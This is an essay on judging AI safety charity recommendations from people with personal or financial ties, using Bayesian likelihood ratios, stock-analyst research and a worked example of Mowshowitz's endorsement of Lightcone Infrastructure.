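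The NIH reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed their bias, but bias was the stronger influence among these analysts. The most obvious difference between the groups is how much they stood to gain. An NIH reviewer might have enjoyed seeing a favourite subject get funded, but an analyst could help to win or lose millions of dollars in fees. The two settings differ in too many other ways to be certain that this explains the results, but it suggests that donors should worry more about a recommender whose salary depends on a charity than about one who merely admires its research. Friendship probably falls in between, though neither study measured it.

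Analysts also rarely recommended selling. The ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations rose from about six to one in the early 1990s to about 50 to one by the end of the decade, according to figures from Michaely and Womack that Cain cites. Investors therefore had to treat a lukewarm rating as a bad one.

### Which investors saw through the ratings?

In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007), Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar examined which investors made this adjustment. They used New York Stock Exchange trading records, treating large trades as those of big investors and small trades as those of individuals.

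| Analyst's rating | Large traders | Small traders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | Did not react | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | Did not react |

Large traders in effect treated every rating as one step lower than stated, and they discounted it further when the analyst's bank had underwritten the shares. Small traders took the ratings literally. Malmendier and Shanthikumar considered both naivety and the difficulty of finding out about analysts' incentives as explanations. Many small donors would face a similar difficulty.

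Donation lists that leave out bad reviews call for a similar adjustment. Mowshowitz, who considers even low confidence high praise, gives high confidence to almost half of the organisations on his 2025 list. Readers would therefore be wrong to treat "low confidence" as a warning or "high confidence" as a rare distinction. The comparison with analysts is loose, because he defines his ratings publicly and nobody pays him fees to please a charity.

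Share prices gave investors a protection that donors lack. If analysts praised a bad company, its share price would eventually fall, and researchers could compare the advice with the returns. Anyone who spotted the problem early could make money by selling, which moved the price closer to what the shares were worth and helped investors who knew nothing about the problem. A large funder who decides that a charity is overrated usually just doesn't give. Small donors then see warm recommendations and an unfilled budget, and may take the charity for a good opportunity.

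## How much should a reader discount a recommendation from someone with a tie?

Large stock traders treat every analyst's rating as one step lower than stated. Donors can't apply a fixed discount like this, because ties around AI safety charities range from a few shared conferences to a shared household, and some ties give the recommender better information. Donors can instead estimate how much more likely someone is to recommend a charity if it is good than if it isn't. The percentages below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI safety recommenders.

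### From a recommendation to a probability

Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing any advice, that a charity has a 20% chance of being good, meaning that someone who knew all the facts would be glad to have funded it. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after a recommendation:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of good charities that the recommender would endorse, divided by the share of ordinary ones. If a recommender with no tie endorses 60% of good charities and 10% of ordinary ones, the ratio is 6, and an endorsement raises the odds that a charity is good to 1.5. The chance that it is good equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, which is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%.

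| Recommender | Endorses if good | Endorses if ordinary | Likelihood ratio | Chance the charity is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tie | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Tie, and easily pleased | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| Tie, and better informed | 90% | 15% | 6 | 60% |
| Unknown: half have the "easily pleased" tie | 70% | 25% | 2.8 | 41% |

In a hypothetical group of 100 charities, 20 are good. The recommender with no tie endorses 12 good ones and 8 ordinary ones. The easily pleased friend endorses 16 good ones but also 32 ordinary ones, so only a third of the friend's recommendations are right.

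The better-informed friend is a bit biased too, and praises 15% of ordinary charities, compared with the stranger's 10%. But this friend also recognises more of the good ones, so their praise is as strong evidence as the stranger's. A reader therefore can't work out the discount just from knowing that a recommender has a tie.

If a friend would praise anything, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20%. Some readers go further and think less of the charity because of the tie, which is a mistake unless the tie is evidence of something bad about the charity.

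The reader's starting estimate can matter more than the recommender's tie. A reader who starts at 10% rises only to 40% after a recommendation from someone with no tie, while one who starts at 40% rises to 57% after a recommendation from the easily pleased friend. Two donors can therefore agree on how biased a recommender is and still disagree about whether to give.

### What disclosure is worth to a reader

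The last row of the table covers a reader who knows that half of all recommenders have the weaker kind of tie, but not which half. The reader has to average the two groups, which gives a ratio of 2.8 and a chance of 41%. This hurts recommenders without ties, because their readers would otherwise have put the chance at 60%. Larks left readers in much the same position in 2021 with a notice telling them to assume a possible conflict anywhere.

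Readers can also easily underestimate how much of the advice comes from people with ties. In this example, people with ties are half of the recommenders but make about 70% of the recommendations, because they endorse more charities.

Disclosure has practical value only if it changes where the money goes. Suppose a donor with $1,000 has an alternative with a 45% chance of being good. Without disclosure, the donor ignores the recommendation, which has a 41% chance. If every recommender disclosed their ties, the donor would follow the ones without any, who make about 29% of the recommendations, and each time would be 15 percentage points more likely to give to a good charity. Averaged over all recommendations, an extra $44 of each $1,000 would reach good charities. If the alternative had a 70% or a 20% chance, disclosure would not change the donor's choice.

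### Choosing the two percentages

The share of ordinary charities that a recommender would praise usually matters most. Cutting it from 40% to 20% doubles the ratio, while the share of good charities they would praise can't rise above 100%. A reader can estimate the share for ordinary charities by imagining ten unremarkable ones run by people with the same tie to the recommender, and guessing how many would get a warm write-up.

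The discount should depend first on the strength of the tie. The LTFF's order in *Request for Feedback*, from partners down to ordinary friends, is a reasonable guide. A reader might guess a discount of 15% for an ordinary friend, 30% for a close friend or a board seat, and 50% or more for a partner or a salary. No study supports those exact figures, though the contrast between stock analysts and science reviewers is a reason to rank financial ties near the top.

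A recommender's past ratings are of limited help in judging bias, because the reader also needs to know how good the rated charities are. Mowshowitz gave high confidence to eight of the 11 charities on his 2025 list with which he had a tie. Suppose he gives that rating to every tied charity that is good. If half of the 11 are good, he must also give it to about 45% of the ordinary ones, so a good charity is 2.2 times as likely to get it as an ordinary one. If 70% are good, he gives it to only 9% of the ordinary ones, and a good charity is 11 times as likely to get it. The same record is therefore consistent with both a fairly biased author and an excellent one.

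Reasons that a reader can check are more useful. In his entry on Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, Mowshowitz warned that he was not the target audience and suggested that donors confirm they were happy with the cost per view, which anyone can do in an afternoon. In his entry on the Center for AI Safety, he mentions its well-known public statement on AI risk, but also credits it with improvements that aren't public, including some he doesn't know about. The full discount applies to those improvements because readers have only his word for them.

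A reader who checks a reason for a recommendation should rely less on the recommender's word for it. For example, a reader who watches the videos and likes them shouldn't also give full weight to Mowshowitz's praise for them, because both judgments rest on the same evidence.

When an author criticizes friends or praises opponents elsewhere in a list, it suggests that their praise is based on merit. Mowshowitz has high confidence in the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, despite "many strong disagreements" with Dean Ball, one of its two AI specialists. He calls Ball perhaps the most important opponent of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill whose supporters he praises elsewhere in the list. This makes it less likely that he recommends only people who agree with him, but it is weaker evidence about how he treats friends, since an author can be fair to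 opponents and still too lenient with friends.

### Advice against the recommender's own interest

A friend's bias makes their praise weaker evidence but their criticism stronger evidence. Suppose a very loyal friend endorses 95% of good charities and 60% of ordinary ones. Their endorsement raises the chance that a charity is good from 20% to only 28%. But they turn down 5% of good charities and 40% of ordinary ones, so a good charity is one-eighth as likely to be refused as an ordinary one, and a refusal cuts the chance to 3%. A refusal from the recommender with no tie would have cut it to 10%.

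This works only if the friend looked at the charity and decided against it, so an absence from a list like Mowshowitz's doesn't count.

Praise for a rival works the same way. *Request for Feedback* describes a fund manager who is building a forecasting platform and has to assess a competitor for the same users. If this manager endorses 30% of good competitors and 2% of ordinary ones, an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 15 and raises the chance that the competitor is good to 79%. Without an endorsement, the chance falls only to 15%, because the manager rarely endorses competitors anyway.

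Someone's interest isn't always obvious. In July 2026, Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender four times, wrote that the SFF's grant process "was clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, and accepted another participant's specific criticisms of it. He made this criticism in a post introducing Lightcone Commons, which he expected to fix the problem and where he was about to become a paid evaluator. He may well be right about the SFF, but his criticism doesn't count as advice against his interest, even though he had taken part in the process he criticized.

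Rivals can also fund each other or trade compliments, so it is worth checking whether a competitor makes grants before giving extra weight to a rival's praise for it.

### Several endorsements from one circle

If two recommenders with no ties each have a ratio of 6 and judge a charity separately, the ratios multiply to 36. The chance rises from 20% to 60% after the first recommendation and to 90% after the second. If the second recommender only repeats the first, the chance stays at 60%.

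Most cases are somewhere in between. Suppose the second recommender copies the first half of the time and otherwise judges independently. Once the first has endorsed a charity, the second will endorse it 80% of the time if it is good and 55% of the time if it is ordinary. The second endorsement then has a ratio of only about 1.5, and raises the chance that the charity is good from 60% to 69%. Copying has removed most of the evidence that the second endorsement appears to add, even though neither recommender has a tie to the charity.

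Endorsements from different organisations can also come from the same person. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, the chairs of the LTFF and its sister fund for infrastructure had both joined Open Philanthropy's staff, and planned to give up their chairs to make the two organisations more separate. During that period, a donor who saw that both the LTFF and Open Philanthropy had backed a charity might have been counting one person's opinion twice. The same could happen now if a charity has an old LTFF grant and new support from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund or Lightcone Commons, because some of the LTFF's managers planned to keep making grants through those two, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

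Discussion between recommenders should improve their recommendations, but it also makes those recommendations less independent. Lightcone Commons arranges debates between its evaluators and lets funders on the platform see the records, so funders can look for evaluators who reached the same view before talking to each other. Readers of public lists have to look for a shared source in the text, such as two authors who cite the same unnamed expert.

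### How to find ties

Most professional ties leave a public record. A reader can search for them in roughly this order, starting with the quickest steps:

1. Read the disclosure, if there is one, and the recommender's own biography. Note every employer, board and fund.
2. Look at the charity's pages for staff, board members and advisers. Old copies in the Internet Archive show people who have since left.
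3. Search for the recommender's name together with the names of the charity's leaders. This often turns up joint papers, podcasts and acknowledgements.
4. Search the public grant databases of Coefficient Giving, the SFF, the LTFF and Manifund. Look for money going to the charity from the recommender's fund, and to the recommender's own organisation from anyone linked to the charity.
5. Read the tax filings. Most American charities of any size file a Form 990 each year, which lists directors and senior staff and has separate schedules for grants to other organisations and for dealings with insiders. ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer has copies. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's register lists trustees and has annual accounts.
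6. Check where the leaders of the charity used to work, on professional networking sites or in old staff lists, and compare the dates with the recommender's career.

Tax filings are often more than a year old, and small projects may have none of their own because a larger charity handles their money. Lightcone was once part of CFAR, so a reader interested in its early finances would need to check CFAR's filings too.

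Friendships, romances and shared homes rarely appear in any of these places. Readers shouldn't look for them in people's private lives. It is better to ask the recommender and accept an answer in general terms.

A search that finds no tie is mildly reassuring. If half of recommenders have the weaker kind of tie and a search finds 70% of such ties, a recommender for whom it finds none still has a 23% chance of having one. The recommendation's likelihood ratio rises from 2.8 to 3.8, and the chance that the charity is good rises from 41% to 49%.

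### What to ask the recommender

Disclosures tend to cover a recommender's current position, but some of the strongest pressures come from past or prospective ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised a set of independence rules for outside organisations that test AI systems. He argued that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that the rules are lenient about ties through friends and family, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also described a hypothetical evaluator who goes easy on a company in the hope of being hired or invited back. His post is a polemic about organisations that test AI systems, but a donation adviser could have any of the same ties.

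A short email could ask:

- In the past three years, have you, your partner or anyone you live with worked for this charity, advised it, or received money from it?
- Do you expect a job, grant, fee or donation from the charity or its funders?
- Without naming anyone, are you close to people there, or have you fallen out with anyone there or at a similar charity?
- Did you think well of the charity before you had these ties?
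- Whose opinions did you rely on, and do those people have ties of their own?
- What is your biggest doubt about it?
- If you couldn't recommend this charity, which would you choose instead?

The last two questions are the most useful, because the answers help even if the recommender is wrong about their own bias. A specific doubt gives the reader something to check, and a second choice with no tie may be nearly as good as the first. A vague answer to the question about doubts is a reason to raise the percentage for ordinary charities.

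Someone who doesn't reply may just be busy. Mowshowitz told the charities on his 2025 list that he would correct mistakes but in most cases didn't have time to discuss his assessments further. Email is also better for the donor than a conversation, because the donor can then decide in private.

### When checking costs more than it is worth

In the earlier example, full disclosure was worth $44 on a $1,000 gift. The reader's own search is worth less because it misses some ties. With the same 45% alternative, a search that finds 70% of ties is worth about $19, which may justify half an hour of work. On a $50 gift the search is worth about $1, so reading the disclosure is enough. On a $100,000 gift it is worth about $1,900, so a day or two of work is reasonable, including emails to the recommender and to someone outside their circle.

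These sums cover only the search for ties. A large donor also has to find out whether the charity is any good, which is often a better use of time because direct evidence makes the recommender's motives less important. For small donors, Mowshowitz worries more that the prospect of doing research will stop them from giving at all.

Small donors can normally take the easier option of giving to a fund that somebody else has vetted, but there are few such funds at the end of 2026. Giving What We Can, which assesses evaluators and funds on donors' behalf, had relied on two funds for reducing catastrophic risks, and both are closing. It approached eight possible evaluators in 2026 and found only one ready for assessment, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. It plans to assess the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. That fund is already open to donors of all sizes, according to *EA Funds is launching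 the Transformative AI Fund*, but anyone who gives now is relying on its managers without an outside assessment. Someone with $100 could reasonably give now or set the money aside for a few months.

### An example: Mowshowitz on Lightcone

The top pick on Mowshowitz's 2025 list is Lightcone Infrastructure. He disclosed ties to it through old friendships and a seat on the board of its former parent. A reader might again start from a 20% chance that the charity is good. Mowshowitz knows Lightcone very well, so if it is good, he would probably recognise that and endorse it, say 90% of the time. Given his ties, a reader might guess that he would also endorse it 30% of the time if it were only ordinary. His endorsement is then three times as likely if Lightcone is good, which raises the chance from 20% to 43%.

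Readers can check some of his reasons. Anyone can read LessWrong and judge whether losing it would matter, and many people in the field have been to the Berkeley venue. He put Lightcone's costs at about $3 million a year, some of which the venue earns back, and readers can compare that figure with Lightcone's filings. His claim that the benefits are many times greater than the costs is a matter of judgement.

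The entry contains little criticism. He grants that the costs are large and that expansion would need the right people, whereas much of his entry on the Foundation for American Innovation is about disagreements. Under his post on Lightcone Commons, a commenter asked why Lightcone always seemed close to bankruptcy at its annual fundraisers. The commenter was repeating rumours, but this is the kind of doubt that a friend might leave out and a donor should ask about. The checkable reasons support a smaller discount and the missing doubts support a larger one, so it seems fair to keep the 30%.

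A second endorsement comes from the SFF recommenders who backed Lightcone in 2025 on a track that did not include Mowshowitz. They move in the same circles as he does, so the reader might treat their view as half independent, as in the earlier example. That brings the chance to 52%.

The result depends heavily on the guess that Mowshowitz would endorse an ordinary Lightcone 30% of the time. A sceptic who puts that figure at 60% ends up at 35%, and someone who puts it at 15% ends up at 69%. A donor whose alternative has a 45% chance should give to Lightcone on the middle estimate but not on the sceptical one. The middle estimate is good enough for a $100 donation, but a donor giving $100,000 should ask Mowshowitz for his biggest doubt and his second choice, and find someone who knows Lightcone's work but has no stake in LessWrong or the venue.

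All of this concerns whether Lightcone is good, but Mowshowitz also said it was the best. Readers should discount that claim more heavily, because a small bias rarely makes a careful author mistake a bad charity for a good one but can easily change which of two strong charities the author ranks first.

The tie has also grown since he wrote the entry. In July 2026, Mowshowitz announced that he would be an evaluator on Lightcone Commons, and he urged funders to join. Lightcone Commons expects its evaluators' fees to pay better than almost anything else in the nonprofit world. In his Giving Tuesday post that December, he promised an update on his top picks, focused on the platform. For praise of Lightcone or its platform from after July, a reader might raise the 30% figure to 50%, which gives a chance of 31% based on his word alone. His 2025 entry is more out of date, but he wrote it before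 the platform opened and he could earn fees there.
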